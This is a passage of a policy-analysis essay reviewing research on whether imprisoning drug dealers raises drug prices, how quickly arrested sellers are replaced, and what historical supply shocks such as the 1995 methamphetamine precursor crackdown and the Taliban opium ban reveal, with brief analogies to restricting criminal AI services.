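Reuter and Caulkins discuss a proposal by the economists Costa Storti and De Grauwe that globalisation made drugs cheaper by increasing competition, lowering labour costs and making trade more efficient. This could explain why prices fell in many Western countries, including those that did not imprison dealers on the American scale, but it does not explain why so much extra punishment failed to offset the savings.

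Dealing may also have become less violent. Among people entering treatment for cocaine, the share over 40 rose from 15 per cent in 1992 to 47 per cent in 2006, and older buyers and sellers are probably less violent. Dealers would then need less compensation for physical danger, but even if that compensation had fallen to zero, the direct saving would have been only about a third of the 1990 price.

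Finally, drug sellers may be unusually willing to take risks. Reuter and Caulkins suggest that a dangerous trade selects for such people because they will accept less extra pay for the danger than others would. Many sellers are also addicted and take part of their wages in cheap drugs. Both factors would help explain why the threat of prison adds less to the price than one might expect. But the price would have fallen only if sellers had become more willing to take risks over time, or if something else had made drugs cheaper to supply. Reuter and Caulkins do not think any of the existing explanations is complete.

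### Did imprisonment raise the price of cocaine?

Kuziemko and Levitt compared states to see whether cocaine prices would have fallen further without the extra punishment. If punishment raises prices, cocaine should have become relatively more expensive in the states where punishment increased most.

They used DEA purchases from 1983 to 1996 to construct a price for each state and year, adjusting for the size and purity of each purchase. They also used an existing set of prices for 31 cities. They compared these prices with drug arrests per resident and the share of drug arrests that led to prison. Their method removed permanent differences between states and any change that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a general improvement in smuggling. It also adjusted for unemployment, income and a few other state characteristics.

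An additional 280 drug arrests a year per 100,000 residents was associated with a 12 to 22 per cent rise in the price of cocaine. But the share of arrests that led to prison had no statistically significant effect on price in any version of the analysis. For an increase of 8 percentage points in that share, the estimated change in price ranged from a 2 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise.

Kuziemko and Levitt applied these results to the changes between 1985 and 1996 and estimated that tougher punishment had raised the price of cocaine by 5 to 15 per cent. (The article also gives a range of 12 to 14 per cent, and an earlier version, Kuziemko and Levitt (2001), gives 10 to 15.) If a gram cost $100 in 1996, it would have cost between $87 and $95 without the extra punishment. With an elasticity of −1, the higher price would have reduced cocaine consumption by 5 to 15 per cent. Kuziemko and Levitt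 thought this was unlikely to justify the cost of the prisons.

The effect is also smaller than the theory implies. By their figures, the number of people sent to prison for drug offences roughly tripled relative to the population. Caulkins and Reuter attributed 24 per cent of the 1990 retail price to the risk of prison. Even if that share was only half as large in 1985, tripling the risk should have raised the price by about 24 per cent. Either dealers charge less for the risk of prison than Caulkins and Reuter estimated, or the data are too poor to reveal the full effect.

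The data are poor. Kuziemko and Levitt dropped the highest and lowest 5 per cent of recorded prices because the results made no sense when they included the most extreme ones. When they allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimates became too imprecise to interpret.

The cocaine market can also affect the number of arrests. If cocaine becomes more popular in a city, its price and the number of arrests may both rise, which would make the analysis overstate the effect of arrests on price. If cheap cocaine prompts the police to make more arrests, the analysis will understate that effect. Kuziemko and Levitt acknowledge that they can't tell in advance which bias is larger. Their result is reasonable evidence that arrests raise prices somewhat, but it gives little support for the claim that imprisoning a larger share of those arrested does so.

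The economist John DiNardo compared cocaine seizures with prices across American states and found no sign that seizures raised prices. Yuan and Caulkins found that prices were generally lower when the authorities made more seizures. But the police seize more when there is more to find, so this doesn't mean that seizures make drugs cheaper.

### How much the ban itself adds

Even if imprisoning more people added little to the price, the ban itself may have added a great deal. Estimating how much requires guessing what cocaine and heroin would cost if they were legal.

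The mark-up between farm and street, which people often cite, is not enough to show that prohibition has had a large effect on drug prices, because some legal goods have comparable mark-ups. Miron (2003), in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices*, calculated that a gram of cocaine sold in the United States for 262 times the price of the coca leaf used to make it, and that heroin sold for 844 times the price of the opium. A cup of hot chocolate in a Boston coffee bar sold for 441 times the price of its cocoa beans, and beer in a bar sold for 556 times the price of its barley.

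Estimates of how much prohibition raises drug prices depend on which legal product drugs are compared with. Ground coffee from a grocery store costs about three times as much as the raw beans. By that standard, prohibition multiplies the price of cocaine by about 80 and that of heroin by hundreds. An espresso costs between 126 and 148 times as much as its beans, which implies that prohibition only doubles the price of cocaine and multiplies that of heroin by six. Miron prefers the espresso comparison because drug users also buy small amounts of a processed product. This is defensible, but a coffee bar also charges for seating and service.

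His other method compares a drug's illegal price with its legal price, so it doesn't rely on the analogy. Cocaine has legal uses as a local anaesthetic and in research, and Miron found that the legal product cost about as much as the illegal one. However, the legal product had only one manufacturer in the United States, and the DEA had found that it sold in Europe for between 13 and 22 per cent of the American price. After adjusting for this apparent monopoly, Miron concluded that illegal cocaine cost about four times as much as it would in a competitive legal market. A similar calculation for heroin gave a factor of 19, but it relied on the price of a tiny research sample and two large adjustments.

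Miron estimated that prohibition multiplies the price of cocaine by 2 to 4 and the price of heroin by 6 to 19. These figures are lower than earlier ones partly because illegal sellers avoid taxes, safety rules and advertising, which he thinks roughly double the price of legal goods. He also assumed that legal drugs would be taxed like ordinary goods, and a special tax like those on alcohol and tobacco would further reduce the difference between legal and illegal prices.

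If illegal cocaine costs $100 a gram, Miron's range implies that the ban accounts for $50 to $75 of that price. Kuziemko and Levitt's estimate implies that the extra punishment introduced between 1985 and 1996 accounts for only $5 to $13.

The gap may exist partly because a modest amount of enforcement is enough to make the drug trade inefficient. Caulkins and Reuter note that dealers dilute and package drugs by hand because the police might find machines, although simple ones could do the work for a small fraction of the cost. Dealers also keep only small stocks where they sell. Once the police are active enough to prevent dealers from running a proper factory, further arrests do not add to this inefficiency.

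Some bans raise prices even less. Reuter and Caulkins cite evidence that illegal bookmakers in the United States charge roughly the same as legal ones. A ban on some kinds of AI service would therefore not necessarily make them expensive. Their price would depend on how much the ban added to the cost of supplying them.

In their review, Pollack and Reuter also found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices, even at the level of the trade that the authorities target. They therefore question whether countries that already enforce their drug laws strictly would gain much by getting tougher.

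Their conclusion could partly reflect the difficulty of detecting an effect. *Otra dimensión de la ineficacia de las intervenciones centradas en la oferta* (2014), a commentary on their article, attributes the shortage of good research to poor price data and a lack of enforcement changes made for reasons unrelated to the drug market. Governments usually get tougher when drugs are already becoming cheaper or more common, and studies that ignore this tend to underestimate how effective enforcement is.

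The price evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that arrested sellers leave a lasting gap in supply. If the government imprisons several times as many dealers and the price doesn't rise, somebody must be willing to supply the remaining customers for no more money than before. These suppliers could be newcomers or existing dealers who are selling more. If the number of customers is also falling, some of the imprisoned dealers may not need replacing. Prices alone don't show which of these happened.

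## Studies of whether arrested sellers are replaced

A more direct way to study replacement would be to count sales before and after arrests. Suppose the police arrest several sellers who together sold 100 doses a day. If other people are selling 60 of those doses a month later, the one-month replacement rate is 60 per cent. The rate might be 20 per cent after a week and 100 per cent after a year, so it means little unless the period is stated.

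The replacement rate measures sales, not people, so it was probably close to 100 per cent in the cousins' crack crew in New York, where the remaining sellers took over an arrested man's hours.

The replacement rate affects whether imprisoning a seller prevents enough harm to justify the cost. Suppose a man sells 100 doses a week, or 5,200 a year, each dose does $20 of harm, and a year in prison costs the government $40,000. If nobody replaces him, imprisoning him for a year prevents $104,000 of harm. If the replacement rate averages 60 per cent over the year, his imprisonment prevents 2,080 doses and $41,600 of harm, which just covers the cost. The government pays about $38 for each dose it prevents at 80 per cent and about $77 at 90 per cent, while at 100 per cent it prevents none.

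The number of sales an arrest prevents also depends on how quickly the seller is replaced. If that takes four weeks, and his successors then sell as much as he did, his customers go without 400 doses. The rest of his sentence prevents no sales, however long it is.

An imprisoned seller may also go back to dealing after his release from prison, while his replacement is still selling. The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) reported that imprisonment seems either to leave reoffending unchanged or to increase it, although most of the studies that found an increase had weak designs.

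### How little anyone has measured

The National Research Council committee that reviewed drug policy in 2001 could not say how often new dealers replace imprisoned ones or how long that takes. Without counts of dealers or sales, researchers often use arrests instead. But arrests can rise because more people are dealing, because the police are trying harder, or because dealers have moved from a flat to the street, where they are easier to see.

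The committee discussed a programme in Oakland, California, that combined arrests with strict enforcement of housing and fire codes at drug-dealing sites. Police contacts with dealers fell in the two blocks surrounding 40 per cent of the sites and rose in those surrounding only 6 per cent. The programme may have driven dealers out of business, or they may have hidden more carefully or moved more than two blocks away.

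The 2014 report stated with much more confidence that research had consistently shown that new recruits quickly replace arrested dealers. It gave the example of a street corner in Milwaukee where the police made 94 drug arrests in three months in the mid-1990s without stopping the trade. This suggests a resilient market, though some of the people arrested may have been buyers, and others may have returned to the corner within days. The claim that the market kept thriving was also a police officer's impression, and a corner could still look busy after losing 30 per cent of its sales.

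Most research on prison and crime cannot show whether arrested drug sellers are replaced, because the United States has no national series on the overall level of drug crime. Roodman reviewed the most credible studies for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and estimated that imprisoning more Americans would have no net effect on crime (*The impacts of incarceration on crime*, 2017). He lists replacement among the factors that can confound such studies. But the FBI's standard "index crimes" leave out drug offences, so studies based on them cannot show whether imprisoning dealers reduces drug sales. Online markets make counting easier, because researchers can follow a seller's listings before and after an arrest.

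### Prison and first-time sellers

Torres and colleagues studied whether newcomers replace imprisoned drug dealers. They reasoned that imprisoning established dealers reduces competition and makes it easier for novices to start, so a higher rate of imprisonment for drug offences should lead to more first-time selling. They tested this with a multilevel model, a statistical method for data on individuals within larger groups. A one-unit increase in this rate was associated with a 15 per cent increase in the odds that a first-time offender would be prosecuted for selling drugs.

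A 15 per cent rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the share of offenders charged. If 20 out of 100 first-time offenders face a drug-selling charge, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Raising them by 15 per cent gives 0.2875, which is about 22 out of 100. How much this matters also depends on how large one unit is compared with the usual differences in the incarceration rate.

The result fits the idea that imprisoned dealers are being replaced, but it could have other causes. When a drug becomes more popular, more people start selling it and more dealers go to prison, even if none of the new sellers is taking a prisoner's place. Prosecutors who get tougher on drugs will also imprison more dealers and charge more new sellers.

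Beginners may also be easier to catch. *Elevated risk of incarceration among street-involved youth who initiate drug dealing* followed a group of young people, 77 per cent of whom had already dealt drugs when the study began. Those who had recently been in jail were more likely to have just started dealing. But the association disappeared when the researchers used jail time reported at the previous interview, before the dealing began. They therefore thought that starting to deal probably increased the risk of jail, which fits earlier research on inexperienced dealers. If so, a police crackdown could increase both the number of prisoners and the number of first-time sellers in court even if it drew in no new sellers.

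Even if imprisonment caused all of the increase that Torres and colleagues found, we wouldn't know the replacement rate, because their measure doesn't capture increased sales by existing dealers or show how much new dealers sell.

### A model of a poor neighbourhood

Chang, Coulson and Wang (2016), in *Optimal Drug Policy in Low-Income Neighborhoods*, tried to calculate the effect instead. In their model, residents of a poor neighbourhood choose between legal work, with some risk of unemployment, and drug dealing, with some risk of prison. As in other models with free entry, they switch until neither option is better, so more arrests of dealers raise the price and reduce sales.

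Let W be the price at which dealing would be as good as legal work if the police arrested nobody. The actual price is

P = W × (r + ρ + τ) / (r + ρ)

Here τ is the rate at which the police arrest and imprison dealers, ρ is the rate at which prisons release them, and r is the rate at which dealers discount future income. Chang and colleagues used American data from around 2002 to set τ at 0.03 a year, ρ at 0.278 (an average sentence of 3.6 years) and r at 0.35. The fraction is about 1.05, so the risk of prison adds only about 5 per cent to the price. The high value of r keeps this figure down, because people who care little about next year's income worry less about losing it. If r were 0.05, the risk of prison would add about 9 per cent.

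The model gives these results for every 10,000 residents when the arrest rate for sellers rises by a tenth:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active dealers | 2,667 | 2,660 |
| Dealers in prison | 290 | 319 |
| All dealers | 2,957 | 2,979 |

In the model, there are 29 more dealers in prison but only 7 fewer on the street, because 22 people have left legal work to start dealing. Every dealer sells the same amount, so the replacement rate is 22 out of 29, or about three quarters. Chang and colleagues call this a strong replacement effect, though about a quarter of the removed sales don't come back.

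Arresting buyers, by contrast, reduces the recruitment of dealers, because lower demand leaves less work for them. Chang and colleagues simulated a 10 per cent increase in the arrest rate for buyers, funded by arresting fewer sellers. In the simulation, the total number of dealers, including those in prison, fell by 22,000 to 25,000, or about 0.4 per cent, and income in low-income neighbourhoods rose by roughly $400 million.

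The change had a negligible effect on drug sales. In one version of the model, it removed 1,828 active dealers out of about 5.5 million. In another, which used a different demand curve, arresting fewer buyers and more sellers reduced dealing slightly. So the main argument for arresting buyers is that it would keep poor residents out of the drug trade and out of prison.

The results depend heavily on several assumptions:

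- Anyone in the neighbourhood can start dealing immediately, and always has drugs to sell. The model therefore can't represent the loss of an importer or a crew boss.
- Prison costs a dealer nothing except the income he would have earned.
- The price elasticity of demand is −0.65. If buyers didn't respond to price at all, the replacement rate would be 100 per cent, and if they responded more strongly it would be lower.
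- About 35 per cent of drug users also sell drugs, which is the share who admitted selling in a survey of people who had been through drug treatment. This makes more than a quarter of the model's low-income population active dealers.
- All the buyers live outside the neighbourhood, and the harm that prison does to them doesn't count.

I would expect the last of these to matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to arrest more buyers.

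Chang and colleagues report that their main conclusion still holds when they let residents buy drugs and let dealers dislike prison for its own sake. But the replacement rate could still be very different. Caulkins and Reuter attributed 24 per cent of the retail price of cocaine to the risk of prison, compared with about 5 per cent of the drug price in Chang and colleagues' model. If dealers demand that much compensation, extra arrests should raise the price more and attract fewer newcomers than the model predicts. But imprisonment has had a weak effect on cocaine prices, which suggests that dealers may not demand that much. The model shows that a replacement rate of about three quarters is plausible, but Chang and colleagues did not observe what happened after real arrests.

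### Who is ready to take over

Starting a crew in the New York crack trade cost about $20,000, the price of a kilogram of cocaine. Street sellers didn't need this money because the boss supplied the vials. The cousins' sellers were between 15 and 38 years old, so the job was open to a wide range of people.

The economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh studied four years of a street gang's financial records. As the 2001 National Research Council committee describes their findings, the gang sold crack for 25 to 150 per cent more than the direct cost of supplying it, not counting risks such as prison. One member quit his fast-food job when his drug income rose and went back to it when that income fell. In the last year of the records, the members' wages from selling rose substantially and they did less legal work. For these people, at least, dealing competed with ordinary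 low-paid jobs, and better pay could attract more sellers.

The findings of other studies in the committee's review are more mixed. Most of the arrested dealers in a Washington study also had legal jobs and seemed to treat dealing as extra income. In Central Harlem, most recruits to the trade were people who were not working or who would otherwise have committed other crimes. In one Baltimore neighbourhood, many dealers lacked the skills and confidence to hold a legal job.

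These differences affect how easily arrested sellers are replaced. A recruit who would have to give up a decent job will join only if the pay is good enough to tempt him. Someone with no other work may accept the existing pay, and a rise in legal wages won't do much to keep him out of the trade unless somebody is willing to hire him.

*Structural vulnerability to narcotics-driven firearm violence*, an ethnographic study of a Puerto Rican neighbourhood in Philadelphia, describes a young man called Leo who had dropped out of high school. His immediate family and nearly all the young men he knew were selling drugs, in prison or dead. He applied for several minimum-wage jobs, including work as a janitor, and asked members of the research team to act as references. Nobody called him back, and he gave up. Meanwhile, his older brother was making a lot of money from drugs.

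Former dealers in other drugs are another source of recruits. *Displacement in the Criminal Labor Market* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of people leaving prison in three states that legalised marijuana. Legalisation raised the share of marijuana offenders who reoffended within nine months by 6 percentage points, from a base of 10 per cent. People who lose one illegal trade may therefore look for another, so if police arrest a heroin dealer while closing a different market nearby, they may push new sellers into the heroin trade.

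All this suggests looking at recruitment directly. If a trade has 1,000 sellers and half leave each year for reasons other than extra enforcement, 500 people have to join each year to keep it the same size. If the police then start imprisoning another 100 sellers a year, the trade will stay the same size if 600 people join each year, but shrink towards 800 sellers if only 500 do. It would also shrink towards 800 without any extra arrests if recruitment fell to 400 a year. A jobs programme that kept 100 people a year from starting would therefore shrink the trade as much as imprisoning 100 more sellers a year, provided that the trade didn't find other recruits instead.

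The criminologist Alfred Blumstein concluded from arrest records that the drug trade in the United States had recruited teenagers in the 1980s both to replace imprisoned adults and to serve a growing number of customers. Between 1985 and 1989, the drug arrest rate for non-white juveniles almost tripled, as did the national rate of imprisonment for drug offences. Arrests of non-white adults had begun to rise several years earlier. Blumstein's explanation seems plausible, but the arrest figures don't show how many teenagers were recruited for each reason.

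### Where replacement should be slow

Importers and wholesalers should take longer to replace than street sellers, because they need rarer skills and contacts and more money. When the 2001 committee wrote its report, American sentencing law made little allowance for this. Selling 5 grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum in federal prison as selling 500 grams of powder cocaine. A street seller whose customers could find someone else the next day could therefore get the same sentence as a wholesaler who might take months to replace.

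Trust can make replacement faster or slower. In research on New York, Curtis and his colleague Travis Wendel distinguished businesses run by relatives or neighbours from larger, more corporate ones with bosses and hired staff. They concluded that police operations were most likely to succeed against the corporate businesses and least likely against those held together by social ties. An outsider would struggle to join a family business, but a cousin who already knows the customers and suppliers could probably step in quickly.

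The effect of an arrest also depends on whether customers know other sellers. In a survey of arrestees in six American cities, cocaine users knew an average of 7 to 26 dealers, depending on the city and the form of the drug, so most could probably switch sellers without much trouble. But a first-time buyer of high-purity powder cocaine in New York usually had to go through a broker.

Even when sales recover quickly, buyers may end up with worse sellers. *Stable patterns, shifting risks* reports interviews with drug users in British Columbia about the province's decriminalisation policy. A few said that their regular dealers had become more cautious and harder to reach because they thought the police were now concentrating on suppliers. Some also reported an increase in inexperienced, low-level dealers, whom they blamed for stronger and more contaminated drugs. These are users' impressions,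 and they don't show that arrests caused the change.

*Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality* found that overdoses in San Francisco became more common near drug seizures in the days afterward, and that the association weakened with distance and time. A similar study in Indianapolis found that the rate of non-fatal overdoses more than doubled near opioid seizures. Police may make more seizures where drug use is already rising, so the seizures may not have caused the overdoses. But people nearby were still using opioids within days of a seizure, whether they got them from new sellers, got them from existing ones or already had them at home.

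## Episodes in which supply was cut or made legal

When the police arrest a street dealer, his suppliers still have drugs for someone else to sell. On a few occasions, the drugs have run short. A shortage is a supply shock if it is large enough to noticeably change a drug's price, its purity or how many people use it. These shocks are a hard test of the claim that demand brings back suppliers, because the buyers still had money to spend. Sometimes other suppliers replaced the lost supply within months, but some shortages lasted for years.

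### Methamphetamine in 1995

In the early 1990s, many American methamphetamine makers relied on ephedrine, an ingredient in legal medicines, as a precursor (a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug). Distributors of products containing only ephedrine did not have to keep sales records. Congress ended this exemption and let the DEA cancel a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine.

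Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent.

The price returned to its old level within four months, but the drug was still weaker than before, so the price was a poor sign of recovery. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests took about 18 months to approach their earlier levels.

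If we take the threefold price rise and the 55 per cent fall in use at face value, the price elasticity of demand was about −0.7, which is within the range of the statistical estimates. The comparison is rough. It counts users instead of doses, and some people may have stopped because they couldn't find methamphetamine at any price.

Felony arrests for methamphetamine also fell by half, presumably because there was less of it for the police to find. Although the shortage kept many people out of hospital, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that it substantially reduced property or violent crime.

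This is some of the best evidence on replacement, because the DEA's action was large and sudden and its date is known. The suppliers it removed were unusually important, yet the market recovered in only a year and a half. *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s*, a summary of the DEA's efforts, describes how traffickers adapted by switching to substitute precursors and diverting shipments from other distributors, both American and foreign. The Swiss, Czech and Indian governments cooperated closely with the United States, but traffickers needed only some sources to remain open.

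Later restrictions had similar results. Many small producers extracted their precursors from cold medicines, so American states limited sales of these medicines, starting at different times. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used these differences to estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. They found no sign that people used less of the drug. Some producers got round the limits by sending groups of people to buy small amounts from many shops, known as smurfing. When Mexico restricted imports of the same chemicals in 2008 and 2009, small American laboratories became more common again.

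A shortage of precursors can also change who supplies the drug. Czech methamphetamine came mostly from small producers until the government restricted the medicines they made it from. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised criminals and foreign nationals then became more involved, while the overall number of arrests did not change. It concluded that such restrictions do not necessarily suppress an established market. If small producers can no longer buy their ingredients at a pharmacy, groups that can import them in bulk gain an advantage.

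### Heroin in Australia from 2001

Heroin became scarce in Australia around the start of 2001. It had come mainly from South-East Asia, and importers had to bring it in by sea or air. The price rose sharply in Sydney, purity fell, and users reported spending much longer looking for a dealer. Among Australians aged 15 to 54, opioid deaths fell from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001.

Heroin gradually became easier to find, and its price fell somewhat over the next couple of years. But deaths did not return to their earlier level, and there were fewer than 400 in 2003. The methamphetamine market had largely recovered from its own shock by that stage.

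Some users switched drugs. Cocaine injecting increased in Sydney for a time, and in other places more people used methamphetamine. Other criminals therefore gained some of the heroin dealers' customers, even though heroin remained less common. Looking only at heroin would overstate how much the shortage reduced the total drug trade.

The cause is less certain than in the American case. The Australian police had recently arrested several major importers and made some very large seizures. But opium production in Myanmar was also falling, and some Asian traffickers may have found methamphetamine more profitable. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* compares the shortage with the events of 1995 and suggests that Australia's geography helped the police cut supply. This seems reasonable, since a distant island with a fairly small market probably had few people capable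 of importing heroin in large amounts. Having so few would also help explain why new importers were slow to appear, whatever had removed the old ones.

### The Taliban's opium ban

In April 2022 the Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan, which then produced most of the world's supply. They largely spared the crop that was already in the ground, so the effect appeared in the 2023 harvest. Surveys by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime recorded the change:

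| Harvest | Land under opium poppy (hectares) | Opium produced (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |

A kilogram of opium cost about $100 before the ban, about $730 in the first half of 2024 and about $570 in 2025. In the simplest competitive theory, a price more than five times as high should have brought a great deal of land back into production. Very little came back, because the Taliban could see poppy fields and were willing to destroy them. Farmers had the land, the skill and a strong financial reason to plant, but they were not free to enter the trade.

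An earlier Taliban ban had reduced the crop by about 90 per cent in 2001. After the Taliban lost power that year, farmers planted nearly as much as before. The shortage of new opium seems to last as long as a government can and will enforce the ban, and we can infer little from this about whether it could become permanent.

The ban was slower to affect heroin users in Europe, and western Europe had no general heroin shortage in the ban's first two years. Traders and wealthier farmers had stored opium from earlier harvests. The UN office estimated these stocks at 13,200 tonnes at the end of 2022, or about two years of production at the pre-ban rate.

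Heroin users are also protected from opium price rises because opium makes up so little of the retail price. Caulkins and Reuter, writing long before this ban, put prices in producing countries at only 1 to 2 per cent of retail prices in rich countries. They noted that Afghan opium prices had swung widely with little or no visible effect on heroin prices in London. By their figures, the rise in the opium price from $100 to $730 would have added only about 6 to 13 per cent to the retail price. However, this assumes that traffickers can still buy as much opium as they want. Once stocks run out, they may have to bid against each other for what remains, and the retail price could rise by much more.

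Growers in other countries replaced only part of the loss, and world opium production fell by about three-quarters in 2023. Myanmar became the largest producer that year, and by 2025 its farmers had planted 53,100 hectares of poppies, their largest crop in ten years, but Myanmar mostly supplies Asia. Synthetic opioids may be a more important replacement because making them requires no poppies.

### The fall in American fentanyl deaths

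Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, had largely replaced heroin in the United States by the early 2020s. Overdose deaths from all drugs reached 112,418 in the year to August 2023, then fell to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). Researchers disagree about how much of this decline a fentanyl shortage caused.

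In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued in *Science* that a supply shock had probably been an important cause. Reuter and Caulkins had spent decades documenting how little extra enforcement seemed to raise drug prices, so their support for this explanation was surprising. According to a University of Maryland summary (Driscoll, 2026), the researchers attribute the shortage mainly to Chinese restrictions on the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl.

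El Financiero's *¿Trump termina con la ‘epidemia’ de fentanilo?* (2026) describes the paper's evidence. According to DEA data, fentanyl powder was purest in early 2023 and less than half as pure by the end of 2024. Forensic laboratories' reports of fentanyl seizures fell 37 per cent from their 2023 peak. From mid-2023, Reddit users increasingly mentioned a fentanyl "drought". The researchers suggest that dealers diluted the drug instead of raising its price, so users got less fentanyl and were less likely to die.

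Deaths also began to fall in Canada in the third quarter of 2023, even though Canadian drug policy was very different. Canadian producers relied more on imported precursors and less on Mexican supplies, and some switched from fentanyl to related drugs. A cause common to both countries would explain the similar timing better than an American treatment programme could.

The case is weakest on what China did. Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026) says information on this is limited and calls the paper "a bit speculative". Reuter himself told reporters only that "we thought we could make a case".

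*The objections*

The main critique is by Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reasoned that if purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen while purity was rising as well as fallen while it was falling. The DEA figures show purity doubling from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent between July 2022 and September 2023, and then dropping from 24.7 to 11.2 per cent by September 2024. Monthly fentanyl death rates changed as follows:

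| Region | While purity rose | While purity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

The West was the only region that fit the expected pattern in both periods. In the Midwest, deaths fell by nearly half while the drug supposedly doubled in strength.

Dasgupta and colleagues also warn that two things can rise and fall together without being connected. The *Science* paper reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, but inflation had a correlation of 0.63 with deaths, and nobody thinks inflation causes fentanyl overdoses. Many American statistics followed a similar path during and after the pandemic, so a falling death rate will correlate with a lot of them.

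The purity figures are doubtful. In 2023 the DEA began concentrating on wholesale seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than drugs sold on the street. This change in what the agency tested may partly explain the apparent rise in purity. That weakens both the original argument and the critics' main test. If purity did not really double in 2022 and 2023, it isn't surprising that deaths did not rise.

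Dasgupta and colleagues' statistical method may also miss a real effect. It tests whether unexpected month-to-month changes in purity match changes in deaths, and it has only 12 to 15 months of data for each period. When they applied it to the whole country over both periods combined (July 2022 to September 2024), each additional percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 more monthly deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, the drop in purity after October 2023 would account for a fall of about 0.35, while the actual falls ranged from 0.72 to 1.02 across the four regions. They do not accept this as a causal estimate, and their diagnostic tests found problems with the model. But if the estimate is roughly right, the drop in purity explains between a third and a half of the decline in deaths.

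Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller share in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*. They compared states by the proportion of seized drugs that contained fentanyl. Nationally, this proportion fell from 28.8 to 23.2 per cent, which their model associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2 per cent of the total decline. Their measure ignores strength, so it would not have changed if dealers had halved the fentanyl in every bag.

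The supply-shock explanation fits the dates less well. Dasgupta reports that overdose death rates peaked before mid-2023 in 45 states, 25 of them in 2020 or 2021. A shortage that began in 2023 cannot have started those declines. It could have made them steeper, since death rates slowed most sharply in 2024 in every region.

*Other explanations, and the recovery in the West*

Overdose deaths may have fallen because fewer people were at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* points out that doctors prescribed fewer opioids, which probably meant that fewer people became addicted. A model published in 2022, before anyone could have known about a shortage, predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023. The Cato Institute's *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* discusses the possibility that many of the people most likely to overdose had already died during the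 pandemic, when overdose deaths surged.

Medical help probably explains less of the fall. In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, Midgette and Reuter (2026) judged that the use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, had changed too little to account for it. Reuter also worked on the *Science* paper, so this is not an independent opinion.

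Urine tests don't depend on what the DEA chooses to seize. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found falling concentrations among people starting methadone treatment. A national study from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (2026), found that fentanyl concentrations among patients in addiction treatment fell by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Weaker drugs would produce this result, but so would patients taking smaller amounts.

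In the West, concentrations fell by 59 per cent up to the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 per cent over the following two years, to about one and a half times their starting level. Meanwhile, evidence of powder became more common in western fentanyl deaths, and evidence of counterfeit pills became less common. Powder is generally stronger. Overdose deaths began to rise in several western states in late 2024. Suppliers in the West seem to have overcome any shortage, and did so with a more dangerous product.

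The evidence best fits a moderate version of the supply-shock explanation. Deaths were already falling in most states for other reasons, and a shortage probably made them fall faster. This episode is weaker evidence about replacement than the 1995 one, because the number of buyers was probably falling too. With fewer buyers, the supply of fentanyl could shrink even if lost suppliers were replaced.

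### Why some shortages last

Authorities often seize drug shipments, but most seizures cause no noticeable shortage. Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers regard a lost shipment as a cost of business and "can usually just replace it". A seizure removes one batch, whereas the loss of an essential ingredient affects every later batch until producers find another source.

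Controlling an ingredient works only if it is scarce. Two companies provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine, so the DEA caused a national shortage when it closed them. The shortage lasted only until traffickers made new arrangements, because other firms made the same chemicals and producers could also change their recipe. Fentanyl makers also have other chemicals and methods available, and Reuter and his colleagues think some have already found alternative sources.

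China's earlier controls on finished fentanyl had a similar weakness. According to Dasgupta, a Chinese production ban in 2018 created an opportunity to move production to Mexico. Dealers in the United States still had suppliers, who were now closer to them.

A shortage can last longer when there are few suppliers and newcomers struggle to replace them. This may have been the case with heroin importers in Australia, but Afghan farmers numbered in the hundreds of thousands and could have resumed planting within a season. They were stopped by a government that controlled the land and had little concern for their incomes, which fell by more than 90 per cent in the first year.

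Even a lasting shortage of one drug may do little to reduce the wider trade if users accept a substitute. Some Australian heroin users turned to cocaine or methamphetamine. Traffickers can also make the substitution themselves by mixing a synthetic opioid into weak heroin, and the buyer may not know.

Criminal AI services depend on models and computer chips. Anyone who has an open-weight model can copy it at almost no cost, so closing one website that hosts it does not end the supply. The chips needed to run a large model are harder to obtain. Like a precursor control, a restriction on chips would be difficult because nearly all buyers have lawful uses for them.

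These comparisons rest on few cases, which are not a fair sample. Researchers pay less attention to attempts to cut supply that had no visible effect, so a list of famous shocks makes cutting supply look more effective than it usually is.

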